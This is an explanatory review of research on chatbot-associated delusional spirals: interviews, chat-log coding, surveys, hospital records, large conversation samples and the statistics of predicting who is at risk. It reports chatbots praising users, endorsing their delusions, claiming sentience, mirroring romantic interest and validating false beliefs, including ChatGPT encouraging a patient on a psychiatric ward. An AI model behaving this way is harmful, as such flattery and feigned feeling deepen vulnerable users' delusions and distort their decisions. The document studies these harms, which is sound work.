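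Beliefs that are not symptoms of illness can also make someone more susceptible to a spiral. OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) describes Small, a 53-year-old Californian writer who had long been interested in New Age ideas and believed in past lives. When ChatGPT told her that she was 42,000 years old, she at first thought it was "absolutely insane", but after many repetitions it began to seem possible. Someone who did not believe in past lives would have started further from that conclusion, and in Chandra and colleagues' simulations the starting belief made a large difference.

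For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through a spiral, all from an online community for people with such experiences. Many had begun with practical tasks and moved on to emotional support, role-play or joint work on a grand theory. Several came to think the chatbot was conscious. Some tried to patent or publicise their work, and some lost sleep or money or damaged their relationships. A poster about the same interviews, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, quotes one participant who thought the chatbot exploited a wish for "discovery and visibility and validation". That wish is common at every level of education, and it may be strongest in people who feel their abilities have gone unnoticed.

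### Chat logs from 19 users

Interviews depend on memory, and people who have recovered from a delusion may misremember how it began. Chat logs avoid this problem. Moore and colleagues collected logs through a survey, run between September 2025 and January 2026, for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. They advertised the survey through a private social media site, public announcements and word of mouth. The Human Line Project also gave them logs with its members' consent, after removing names and other identifying details. The researchers excluded logs that were not in English, were hard to process or showed no sign of delusions, which left 391,562 messages from 19 people.

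The team read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as a claim that the chatbot has feelings. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then scored how well each code fitted every message, given the three messages before it. To check the results, three researchers each judged the same 560 messages without seeing the model's labels. The model's labels matched the majority judgment 78% of the time, but reliability differed greatly between codes. The last column below shows how many of the messages the model flagged in this check were also flagged by the researchers.

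| Content of the message | Average share of messages | Flags that researchers confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21% | 13 of 14 |
| User claims or implies that the chatbot is sentient | 21% | 7 of 12 |
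| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

Each share is a percentage of either the chatbot's or the user's messages, averaged over the 19 people. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way. The figure for grand significance is probably too high. If researchers would have confirmed only 4 in 13 of all the flags for it, the true share would be about 12%, though they often disagreed with one another about this code too. The figure for sentience claims is much more reliable. In all but one of the logs, the chatbot claimed to have emotions or otherwise presented itself as sentient.

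About half of the logs involved a pseudoscientific theory, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and about half involved the idea that the chatbot was conscious. People often began by using the chatbot for ordinary tasks. One person asked for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot played. Another fell in love with a character while writing a screenplay.

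Most of the conversations were short, with a median of 14 messages, but the longest had 5,067. Moore and colleagues found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative point. After a chatbot claimed to be sentient, it was more than 50% longer. These messages may have kept people talking, but the analysis did not adjust for differences between users, so it could also be that people who formed romantic attachments had longer conversations about everything. When a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would do so within the next three messages were 7.4 times as high as usual.

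The study has no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm, so it cannot show whether praise in 65% of messages is unusual or whether the praise made these conversations dangerous. Moore and colleagues say that their codes describe the 19 cases and should not be used to tell delusional conversations from others. Most of the messages whose model is known were exchanged with GPT-4o, an especially sycophantic model that OpenAI has since withdrawn. But *DelusionEval* (2026) tested newer chatbots using transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals, and found that the chatbots still responded in ways characteristic of the spirals.

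#### What the logs reveal about the users

The logs contain far more information about the chatbot than about the people. The Human Line Project supplied no demographic details, and the survey's questions were optional. Only four or five people, mostly men between 30 and 55, gave their age and gender. Moore and colleagues report nothing about income, occupation or schooling, and they had no medical records. The most detailed study of delusional spirals so far therefore cannot show whether disadvantaged people are over-represented, even among its own participants.

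The chat logs contain a clue about users' mental health. The model flagged messages in which users said they had, or thought they had, a mental disorder, and 15 of the 19 people sent at least five flagged messages. When the researchers checked ten of these flags, they confirmed only six. If each flag had a 40% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that five flags were all wrong would be about 1%. But errors probably cluster, because a user who often discusses a relative's illness could set off many false flags.

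This figure and the Human Line Project's 60% measure different things, so they can differ even though many of the 19 came from the project's support group. The code includes self-diagnoses and common conditions such as ADHD, and it would also include a diagnosis that someone received because of the spiral. A person could have had no psychiatric history before using the chatbot and still be among the 15. But the code also includes problems that a member might not mention when asked about a history of mental illness, so the 60% may overstate how many were entirely well.

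The logs also suggest that these users were often lonely. In 16 of the 19 logs, the model flagged at least five messages in which the user felt alone or misunderstood, and researchers confirmed nine of ten such flags. As with cult members, isolation could have come before the heavy use or resulted from it.

### Whether chatbots cause delusions or reveal an illness

Clinicians disagree about how much the chatbot contributes. One view is that chatbots mainly reveal or worsen an illness that was already developing. People with psychosis have long built new technology, including radio and television, into their delusions, so a chatbot's presence in a delusion doesn't show that it caused the illness. A person who is becoming manic may sleep less, talk more and have grand ideas, all of which could lead to long conversations with a chatbot. Karthik Sarma, a co-author of the American case report,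 calls this a "chicken and egg" problem in UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*.

The American woman's second episode supports this reading. Her delusion about her brother returned even though the new chatbot encouraged her much less. She had again been losing sleep and taking a stimulant, and she had stopped her antipsychotic. But the episode is imperfect evidence, because GPT-4o had already helped to build that delusion. Pierre and colleagues concluded from her logs that the chatbot had clearly played a part in forming her delusions before her first admission and was not merely their subject.

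The Danish man's psychiatrists go further and think the chatbot helped cause his illness. He said that without ChatGPT "it would never have happened". His case is stronger evidence than hers that the chatbot contributed, because he had no earlier diagnosis, took no stimulants and generally slept well. But he was under severe stress, and neither he nor his doctors can know what would have happened if he had never uploaded his diary.

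The cases that Morrin's team analysed lacked hallucinations and disordered thought, as he also described in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*. This makes it less likely that most of these people were simply in the early stages of schizophrenia. It does not rule out mania, which can produce grandiose delusions and then pass, and which doctors considered in both of the hospital cases.

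In Mehta and colleagues' models of the chat logs, the chatbot's messages helped to predict the user's, which is evidence against the idea that users' delusions developed independently. A delusional message from the chatbot had a weaker immediate effect on the user than a delusional message from the user had on the chatbot, but its influence lasted longer. This influence also varied between users, and was about three times as strong for someone one standard deviation above the average as for someone one standard deviation below it. That would be direct evidence that susceptibility differs, but with only 19 people the estimate is very uncertain. The chatbot's messages could also come first without causing the user's, if the chatbot responds to subtle signs of growing mania before the user says anything plainly delusional.

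#### Why "no diagnosis" does not mean "no predisposition"

People have no history of a psychiatric disorder before their first episode. Bipolar disorder often begins in the late teens or twenties, so the lack of a psychiatric history in a man of that age is weak evidence that he was never at risk. Seven months without symptoms are reassuring, but some people go years between their first and second manic episodes.

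A record can also omit existing problems. Pierre and colleagues list many that a doctor would find only by taking a careful history, including mild mood or psychotic symptoms that never led to a diagnosis, recent trauma, heavy use of caffeine or cannabis, and relatives with psychosis. They also list traits that no doctor would treat, such as belief in the paranormal or a tendency to be impressed by profound-sounding nonsense. Journalists who write that someone had no history of mental illness are usually relying on what the person and the family told them. In Brooks's case, even a psychiatrist and a therapist disagreed about whether he had been ill during the spiral.

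If any delusion counts as proof of a hidden predisposition, however, no case could count against the view that chatbots only reveal illness. A predisposition also does not make an episode inevitable. Someone with a slightly raised lifelong risk of mania might never have an episode until they use a chatbot that praises every idea during a bad month. In that case the predisposition and the chatbot would both be causes. According to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, a newsletter article, Pierre thinks that troubling cases are rare and more likely in people with existing mental-health problems, but that they can occur in people without any. He said these people typically use chatbots for hours on end and neglect company, sleep or even food.

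### How cases become known

One well-documented case of a person who is not poor, uneducated or mentally ill is enough to refute the claim that only such people are at risk. Case reports alone can't establish how likely anyone is to be affected, however many there are, because that also requires knowing how many similar people used chatbots and came to no harm.

Known cases are also not representative of all cases. The Danish man's case became known because he read a newspaper article on American cases about six months after leaving hospital and wrote to the journalist. Jim found the Human Line Project through a news story on his phone. Both had to recover, see the chatbot as part of the cause, and be willing to tell strangers about it. People who are still deluded seldom join a support group for people who have recovered, and those who have died depend on relatives to report what happened.

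Educated people probably find it easier to contact a support group or a journalist. If graduates were three times as likely as other victims to do so, they would make up three-quarters of the known cases even if the two groups had equal numbers of victims. Victims of large frauds similarly file more than their share of complaints. Journalists may add to the imbalance by choosing people who can explain what happened and still have their chat logs. They also have a reason to prefer people with no psychiatric history, since a delusion in a previously healthy accountant is more surprising than one in a patient with schizophrenia.

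Psychiatrists' cases have roughly the opposite bias. They include only people who became ill enough to need treatment, and a hospital's patients are more likely than a newspaper's interviewees to have been ill before. Doctors may also not learn about the chatbot unless they ask. The Danish man mentioned it on arrival at the emergency department, but nobody followed up, and ChatGPT continued to encourage him while he was on the ward.

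## How risk is spread across users: surveys, health records and conversation samples

Several recent studies supply the comparison that case reports lack, by surveying chatbot users, searching hospital records or analysing large samples of conversations.

### Young adults with signs of psychosis risk

Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants completed a 21-question screening questionnaire about possible early symptoms of psychosis and how distressing each was. Based on these scores, Buck and Maheux classed 267 of the 952 people in the analysis (28%) as at elevated risk. A high score is not a diagnosis, and most people in this group will never develop a psychotic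 disorder.

The two groups were about equally likely to have used a chatbot (90% of the elevated-risk group and 88% of the rest). The table compares the 846 people who had.

| | Elevated risk | Low risk | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses chatbots several times a day | 22% | 10% | 2.56 |
| Starts six or more conversations on a day of use | 18% | 9% | 2.10 |
| Usually spends more than 30 minutes per session | 13% | 10% | 1.32 |
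| Sees a chatbot as a friend | 51% | 29% | 2.52 |
| Sees a chatbot as a therapist | 46% | 22% | 3.08 |
| Agrees that AI can reveal that they are special, unique or powerful | 28% | 9% | 4.09 |
| Has discovered hidden truths about the world through AI | 18% | 4% | 5.76 |
| Gets facts from AI about how others are working to harm them | 17% | 3% | 6.32 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in session length. People at elevated risk used chatbots more often, but their sessions were not clearly longer. Risk scores were also more strongly correlated with using AI for emotional support (0.33) than with using it for learning or routine tasks (about 0.15).

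Heavier use can explain only part of the gap in delusion-related experiences. People at elevated risk were about twice as likely to be heavy users, but more than five times as likely to say that AI had given them facts about how others were working to harm them. If heavy use alone explained the gap, the two ratios would be about the same.

However, the two questionnaires overlap, just as questionnaires for paranoia and conspiracy belief do. Someone who suspects that other people are plotting against them will probably have some suspicions about AI too. People who tend to agree with any survey statement would also score high on both. And some of the statements about AI are not very strange. One was that AI systems use their users' data to influence world events, which a person might reasonably believe after reading about targeted advertising in elections.

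The low-risk group also matters because it is two and a half times as large. It included 22 of the 65 people who said they had discovered hidden truths through AI. For each of the 16 statements about AI, between about a third and just over half of those who agreed were at low risk. People who score high on the screening questionnaire are much more likely to have these experiences, but the questionnaire misses many of the people who report them.

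#### Why one survey cannot settle the direction

Among people who used chatbots several times a day, 47% had elevated risk scores, compared with 26% of other users. This gap could arise in at least three ways. A person who is becoming suspicious of friends may start confiding in a chatbot instead. Another may begin with few symptoms, use a chatbot heavily and become more suspicious because it keeps agreeing. A third may lose a job and sleep badly, and as a result develop symptoms and spend more time online. The survey measured symptoms and chatbot use at the same time, so all three people could give the same answers.

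Researchers could follow people over time, measuring symptoms and chatbot use in January and again in July, then check whether heavy users had developed more symptoms than light users who started with the same score. This would make it less likely that the symptoms had come first. It would not rule out the third history, because a break-up in December could lead to both heavy use in January and symptoms by July.

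Buck and Maheux do not assume that the effect is harmful. A chatbot that gently questioned a paranoid idea or encouraged someone to see a doctor could reduce symptoms, and people at elevated risk would then benefit most because they use chatbots often. The survey shows that such conversations are common in this group, but it does not show how they turn out.

### Chatbots in psychiatric records

Hospital records, unlike surveys, contain diagnoses made by professionals. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a study in which the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and his colleagues searched the records of one region's psychiatric services. The records covered 53,974 patients and included more than 10 million clinical notes from September 2022 to June 2025. A search for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read these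 notes and judged that 38 patients might have been harmed.

Delusions were the most common problem (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (6) and eating disorders (5). Chatbots had helped some of the patients with eating disorders count calories. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their illness or easing loneliness, and 20 who used them for practical tasks.

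The 38 patients are 0.07% of the total, but this doesn't show how often chatbots harm psychiatric patients, because nobody asked the patients about chatbots systematically. Doctors can also miss a chatbot's role even when a patient mentions it, as they did with the Danish student. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of people used chatbots for their mental health. Use was less common for much of the period the Danish records cover, but if even 5% of the patients had used chatbots this way, that would be about 2,700 people, and the notes mention chatbots for only 126.

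Aarhus University reported that Østergaard advised people with severe conditions, including bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, to be careful with chatbots. This is a sensible precaution, and it fits what psychiatrists know about these illnesses. But because everyone in the study was a psychiatric patient, the records cannot show whether patients were at greater risk than other people, or by how much.

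*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, a 2026 American preprint, searched Vanderbilt University Medical Center records from December 2022 to April 2026 and compared the 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI. Three raters judged that 28 of them had AI psychosis. Another 17 had used AI without apparent harm, and the other 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded conversations with it.

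About 61% of the patients with AI psychosis (17 of 28) were having their first psychotic episode, a significantly larger share than in the other two groups. This gives some support to the claim that many people with AI-associated delusions had never been psychotic before. They may already have been unwell, though, since early symptoms can last for months or years before a first episode. In 18 of the 28 cases, the raters thought that AI had mainly amplified an existing problem.

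First-episode patients may also stand out because of their age and the questions doctors ask them. They tend to be younger than other patients with psychosis, so they may use chatbots more. Doctors also ask new patients more about recent events than they ask readmitted patients they have treated for years. Most of the cases came after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. The preprint links this timing to the model's sycophancy, but the number of chatbot users also grew rapidly in those years.

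### A sample of 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had AI models rate and summarise the conversations. One rating, "reality distortion potential", measured how likely a conversation was to give the user false beliefs. The models rated this potential as severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied made-up information.

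Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048%, the user showed signs of having actually adopted a distorted belief. Some thanked Claude for opening their eyes to a conspiracy, and some had ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. Most still held the belief when the conversation ended. Sharma and colleagues think the true rate is higher, because people who act on a false belief often don't return to tell the chatbot.

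Claude most often validated a false belief the user already held, and the user then built on its reply. It rarely invented the belief itself. In most groups of similar conversations, the distortion grew over the conversation, and users seldom tested their ideas against reality. This resembles the feedback in Chandra and colleagues' simulations.

These rates count conversations, so they don't measure the share of users at risk. Twenty severe conversations could come from twenty people or from one. The rates are also sensitive to small rating errors. The AI rater was within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, from none to severe. If the AI rated one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, about two-thirds of the 0.076% would be false alarms.

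Risk varied widely with the subject of conversation. Sharma and colleagues also rated whether users were handing over their moral judgments or personal decisions to Claude. At least one of the three kinds of potential was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. Two people who use Claude equally often can therefore differ greatly in how often they have risky conversations.

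#### Vulnerability as a state

Sharma and colleagues found severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300. They use "vulnerability" to mean distressing circumstances, such as a mental health crisis, isolation or a major change in the user's life. These circumstances are mostly situational, though some are clinical. Isolation and trouble in relationships were the most common forms, followed closely by mental health problems. Material hardship, such as losing a home, was less common. Their measure therefore counts disadvantage only when it has produced a crisis, and they do not compare users by income or schooling.

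The more vulnerable the user seemed, the more often a conversation had the potential to distort beliefs, judgments or actions. Sharma and colleagues then checked which conversations with at least moderate potential also showed signs of actual harm. Such signs were more common when users were vulnerable or dependent on Claude, but the differences were largest for users who treated Claude as an authority, for example by asking its permission to make everyday decisions, and for users who were emotionally attached to it.

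These two features describe a relationship with a chatbot, which can develop in someone with no obvious vulnerability. They are also consistent with the experiments in which trust in AI predicted belief change better than education did. But part of the association may come from the method. Users who are attached to Claude probably tell it more about their lives, which gives the rater more chances to notice that they acted on a false belief. The same AI model rated both the relationship and the harm from the same text, so an alarming conversation may have received high ratings on both.

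Users seemed to like many of the risky conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a larger share of positive ratings than average. So did conversations in which a user had apparently adopted a distorted belief. Someone who has accepted a false belief has no reason to complain about it. Ratings were below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that went against their own values, often because they regretted sending a message it had written for them.

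### Signs of psychosis and mania among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that the company had more than one billion weekly users by September 2026. If the rate has not changed since 2025, about 700,000 people a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

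That number is large, but it cannot show that ChatGPT makes anyone ill. The World Health Organization estimates that about one in 300 people (0.33%) has schizophrenia, nearly five times OpenAI's figure even without counting bipolar disorder. Many people with these illnesses have no active symptoms in a given week or do not reveal them to a chatbot, so OpenAI's lower figure is not reassuring either. To learn whether ChatGPT causes or worsens symptoms, OpenAI would need to compare its users with similar people who do not use it, or compare users' symptoms before and after they started.

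OpenAI also warns that its system can't catch most real cases without some false alarms, and that better methods could change the estimates considerably. The Danish, Claude and ChatGPT figures are all close to 0.07%, but this is a coincidence, because the Danish figure counts patients over almost three years, the Claude figure counts conversations, and the ChatGPT figure counts weekly users.

### Poverty, migration and psychotic illness

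None of these studies reports whether poorer or less educated people were more likely to be harmed. There is good reason to suspect they might have been, because psychotic disorders are more common among poor people, migrants and ethnic minorities, and these differences are much larger than the correlations between disadvantage and conspiracy belief.

*A meta-analysis of the risk for psychotic disorders among first- and second-generation immigrants* (Bourque, van der Ven and Malla, 2011) reported that, compared with the native population, migrants developed psychotic disorders at 2.3 times the rate and their children at 2.1 times. *Treated Incidence of Psychotic Disorders in the Multinational EU-GEI Study* (Jongsma, Gayer-Anderson and colleagues, 2018) reported about 21 new cases per 100,000 people a year across 17 areas of Europe and Brazil. The rate was 1.6 times as high among ethnic minorities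 as among the majority, and it was lower in areas where more people owned their homes.

Illness can cause poverty, which explains some of the association between psychosis and low income. People often become less able to work or study in the years before a first episode, so they may already be poor when a doctor first sees them. This cannot explain the association with ethnicity, because illness does not change a person's ethnicity. Migrants' children have nearly the same risk as migrants, so it is unlikely that migration mainly attracts people already predisposed to psychosis, or that the journey itself is the main cause.

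Many researchers think that discrimination and exclusion contribute to the difference in psychosis rates between ethnic groups. If so, people from minorities should be at less risk when they live among others from their own group. Consistent with this, Baker, Jackson and colleagues (2021) found in *The ethnic density effect in psychosis* that the odds of psychosis rose by about 20% for every 10-percentage-point fall in the share of neighbours from a person's own group. Some of the difference between groups may also come from doctors who mistake distress or unfamiliar beliefs for psychosis in patients from another culture.

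A doubled risk of psychotic illness need not double the risk of an AI-associated delusion, because people without such an illness can also have one. Suppose that 2% of disadvantaged people and 1% of other people have a psychotic illness, and that both groups use chatbots equally. Suppose also that an AI-associated delusion affects one in 10,000 users without such an illness and is ten times as common among users with one. The expected number of cases per 10,000 users is then

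disadvantaged users: 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 1 = 1.18

other users: 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.09

Disadvantaged users would have only 8% more risk than others, even though they are twice as likely to be ill and illness raises the risk tenfold. Most cases in both groups would occur among the large majority without an illness. If illness raised the risk a hundredfold, the average risk would be 2.98 times that of a user without an illness for disadvantaged users and 1.99 times for others, so disadvantaged users would have 50% more risk.

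How much disadvantage matters therefore depends on how strongly chatbot delusions are tied to existing illness, and clinicians disagree about that. Disadvantage would also matter more if discrimination or exclusion made people susceptible in ways that do not lead to a diagnosis. For example, someone whom employers and officials have treated badly may have good reason to prefer a chatbot's advice to theirs. These possibilities are a reason for future studies of chatbot harm to collect data on income, schooling and ethnicity.

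### Who uses chatbots

As with fraud, differences in exposure could cancel out or outweigh a difference in susceptibility. In early 2025, the Pew Research Center found that about half of American adults with a university degree had used ChatGPT, compared with 18% of those with a high-school education or less. At those rates, less educated people could be twice as susceptible as graduates and still have fewer cases per person.

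The gap may have changed since then, because many more people now use chatbots. Having tried ChatGPT is also a poor measure of exposure to the long personal conversations that delusional spirals usually involve. A graduate who uses a chatbot all day to write software may have fewer of these conversations than an unemployed person who talks to one every evening.

The kind of chatbot people use can also differ with income. In a 2025 Pew survey of American teenagers, 62% of those in households with incomes of $75,000 or more used ChatGPT, compared with 52% of those in poorer households. Character.AI, which offers conversations with invented characters, was more common among the poorer teenagers (14%) than the richer ones (7%). If these conversations are riskier than help with homework, poorer teenagers could be exposed to more risk even though fewer of them use the most popular chatbot.

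## Whether people at risk can be identified in advance

A group can have a much higher risk than other people even though almost none of its members come to harm. *Demographics as predictors of suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) cites American figures in which 13.4 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year and men's odds are 3.5 times women's. These figures imply that about 21 men in 100,000 die by suicide each year. Being male is a risk factor, but a doctor who expected every male patient to die by suicide within the year would be wrong more than 99.9% of the time. A chatbot developer that tried to identify users at risk of a delusional spiral would face the same difficulty.

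### False alarms when harm is rare

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that one user in 1,000 will be harmed, and that a test catches 80% of these users but wrongly flags 5% of the others. Among a million users, the results would be:

| | Will be harmed | Will not be harmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 49,950 | 50,750 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 949,050 | 949,250 |

Only 800 of the 50,750 flagged users, or 1.6%, are truly at risk. This percentage is the test's positive predictive value. If s is the share of at-risk users the test catches, f the share of other users it wrongly flags and b the base rate, then

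positive predictive value = sb ÷ [sb + f(1 − b)]

When harm is rare, nearly everyone is a potential false alarm, so the false-positive rate (f) matters most. For half of the flags to be correct, f would have to fall from 5% to about 0.08%.

The test is still informative, because a flagged user has about 16 times the average risk. Whether that is good enough depends on how the flag is used. Replying slightly more carefully to all 50,750 flagged users would do little harm, but suspending their accounts to protect 800 of them would be hard to defend.

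Adding a second test can help. If it were as accurate as the first and made its errors independently, about 20% of the users flagged by both tests would be at risk, but both tests would flag only 64% of the users who needed protection. Repeating a test can produce more false alarms. If a developer ran the first test every week and acted on any single flag, it would wrongly flag about 93% of users who were not at risk at least once a year, assuming independent errors.

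### How many cases come from a high-risk group

Even a perfect list of high-risk users might not include most of the people who come to harm. Suppose that a share p of users has R times the risk of everyone else. The group produces cases in proportion to pR, and the other users produce them in proportion to 1 − p, so the group's share of all cases is

pR ÷ (pR + 1 − p)

The table applies this formula to a high-risk group that makes up a fifth of users. The risks and the safeguard's effect are again invented.

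| Risk in the group, compared with other users | Group's share of all cases | Cases prevented by removing 80% of the group's risk |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 20% | 16% |
| 2 times | 33% | 27% |
| 5 times | 56% | 44% |
| 10 times | 71% | 57% |

A universal safeguard that removed 30% of everyone's risk would prevent 30% of cases. That is more than the targeted safeguard would prevent if the group had double the risk, the same if it had 2.4 times the risk, and less if it had five times the risk. The result also depends on how well each safeguard works. If the targeted one removed only half of the group's risk, it would prevent 28% of cases even at five times the risk, slightly fewer than the universal one.

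### Rose's argument for protecting everyone

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose made the classic case for universal measures in a 1985 paper, "Sick individuals and sick populations". As *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* (2026) explains, Rose separated the question of why one person falls ill from that of why one population has more illness than another. A high-risk strategy finds and protects susceptible people, while a population strategy tries to lower the risk for everyone.

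The prevention paradox is Rose's observation that a measure can greatly benefit a population while offering little to each person who takes part. Some writers use the term for the related fact that most cases of a disease can come from the many people at low or moderate risk. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* (2022) gives the example that moderate drinkers account for more of the total alcohol-related disease than heavy drinkers because there are so many more of them.

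Walsh, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *How many future dementia cases would be missed*, checked whether the same is true of dementia. They applied five published prediction methods to about 30,000 people in Norfolk, England, and followed their health records for 29 years. Four of the methods produced a score. The highest-risk fifth accounted for 32% of later cases on the best of these, about 1.9 times the risk of everyone else, and 24% on the weakest. About eight in ten high-risk people never received a dementia diagnosis. High scorers were also more likely to die during the study, so some may have died before they could develop dementia, which would make the scores look less accurate than they were.

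There are standard objections to relying on population measures. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* (2020) points out that targeting a high-risk group can be more efficient when cases cluster in it, as in the lower rows of the table above. According to *Combating Disease Mongering* (2006), Rose himself warned that a universal measure exposes everyone to its side effects although few people benefit, and that people have little motivation to take part. A chatbot that questioned every user's ideas more sharply could similarly annoy or discourage many people who were never in danger.

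Another weakness of high-risk strategies is that the people at highest risk are not always those whom treatment helps most (*The High-benefit Approach*, 2025). A user who is already manic might ignore a warning that would stop someone with a milder false belief.

*Will Cardiovascular Disease Prevention Widen Health Inequalities?* (2010) reports that Rose favoured using both strategies, and it gives examples of population measures against heart disease, such as Finland's halving of the salt in processed food. Eating bread with less salt takes no effort, so poor motivation is less of an obstacle than in an exercise campaign. Training a chatbot to flatter less would have the same advantage, though some users might miss the flattery.

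### Lessons from suicide prediction

Psychiatrists have spent decades trying to identify the people who will attempt suicide. A meta-analysis by Joseph Franklin, Jessica Ribeiro and colleagues, *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (2017), combined 365 studies that measured risk factors and then followed people over time. No broad category of risk factor predicted suicidal thoughts, attempts or deaths much better than chance, and prediction had not improved in 50 years of research. Few of the studies tested many risk factors in combination, so the researchers recommended machine learning, which can search medical records for complicated patterns.

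The newer results are better but still disappointing. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies covering 35 million records. In studies that followed whole groups of people, the algorithms caught only about 45% of those who later died by suicide or went to hospital after harming themselves. About 6% of the people flagged as at risk of suicide later died by suicide, and about 17% of those flagged as at risk of self-harm later went to hospital for it. Spittal and colleagues concluded that the algorithms were no better than older risk questionnaires and too inaccurate to decide who should get treatment.

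Some individual studies reported far better figures because of how they chose their patients. In one study of 600 children treated in American emergency departments, nearly half had harmed themselves, and 90% of the algorithm's flags were correct. If only 2.1% of the children had harmed themselves, the average in the studies that followed whole groups, about 18% of an equally accurate algorithm's flags would have been correct. The same problem arises when researchers test a detector on equal numbers of delusional and ordinary chatbot conversations.

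Targeting can still be useful when positive predictive value is low. Spittal and colleagues describe an algorithm for mental-health patients in which the top 5% of risk scores accounted for 48% of suicides over the next 90 days. By the share-of-cases formula, those patients had about 18 times the risk of the others. A measure that removed 80% of their risk would prevent about 38% of suicides among all the patients, even though nearly everyone who received it would have survived without it. Spittal and colleagues also cite a simulation in which a programme of regular contact with flagged patients was worth its cost even if the algorithm identified only 17% of cases.

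They object that patients an algorithm misses may get no help. For people who come to hospital after self-harm, they recommend assessing everyone's needs and offering effective care without first sorting patients by risk. This is a universal measure within a group already at high risk, about 16% of whom harm themselves again within a year.

### Predicting from a user's background

Demographic data is probably the easiest information for a developer to get and the least useful for predicting who will have a delusional spiral. Huang and colleagues combined 159 studies that used characteristics such as age, education, employment and socioeconomic status to predict suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The effects were weak, and no single characteristic was a strong predictor. For education and socioeconomic status, the researchers compared the most extreme groups in each study, such as people with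 advanced degrees and people who left school after middle school, which should have made any effect easier to see.

Suicide and delusional spirals may have different causes, and the chatbot studies described so far do not report whether income or schooling predicts harm. But if less schooling correlated with proneness to spirals at 0.1, about as strongly as it does with conspiracy belief, and the most prone one in 1,000 users came to harm, the less educated half of users would account for about 63% of cases. A safeguard that covered only that half and cut their risk by 80% would prevent about 51% of all cases, compared with 40% if it covered a random half of users. Targeting by schooling would therefore help somewhat, but more than a third of cases would occur among the better-educated users it left out.

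Clinical history should be more informative, at least for psychotic illness. But if, as in the earlier example, 1% of users had such an illness and ten times the risk of others, protecting them completely would prevent only 9% of cases. At a hundred times the risk, it would prevent half. A warning could still be very valuable to the people in that group. However, developers don't normally have their users' medical records, and if the Human Line Project is right that most of its members had no history of mental illness, searching those records would have missed most of them.

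A questionnaire can find people who have symptoms but no diagnosis. Buck and Maheux's survey of young adults gives a rough idea of how well one might work. Among chatbot users, their screening questionnaire flagged as at elevated risk about 66% of those who said they had discovered hidden truths through AI, and about 25% of those who did not. If it were equally good at predicting a harm that affects one user in 1,000, about one in 380 of the people it flagged would experience that harm. This estimate is generous, because the survey did not test whether scores predicted later experiences. A user who distrusts the company behind the chatbot may also refuse to answer or hide their symptoms.

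### Detecting a spiral in the conversation

A user's messages can reveal changes, such as a week without sleep, that a medical record or an old questionnaire would miss. The clearest signs may appear only after the spiral has begun, so this is early detection more than prediction. Early detection could still be useful. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) cites evidence that early psychotherapy can substantially reduce the number of people who go on to develop psychosis, and suggests that chatbots might help identify people at risk.

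In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) trained software to recognise delusion-related language on Reddit. Half of the 3,000 posts came from forums such as r/Paranoia, and the other half from forums such as r/Cooking. On posts set aside for testing, the software caught 88% of the delusion-related ones, and 94% of its flags were correct. This implies that it wrongly flagged 5% to 6% of the ordinary posts. If only one message in 1,000 were delusion-related, about 1.5% of the software's flags would be correct, almost the same as in the invented test described earlier.

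The software may also detect topics more than delusions, since a post about hearing voices differs from a recipe in many ways. When two people labelled 100 of the posts, their labels matched the forum type for only 80. The software's scores agreed with human ratings 76% of the time on messages from simulated chatbot conversations.

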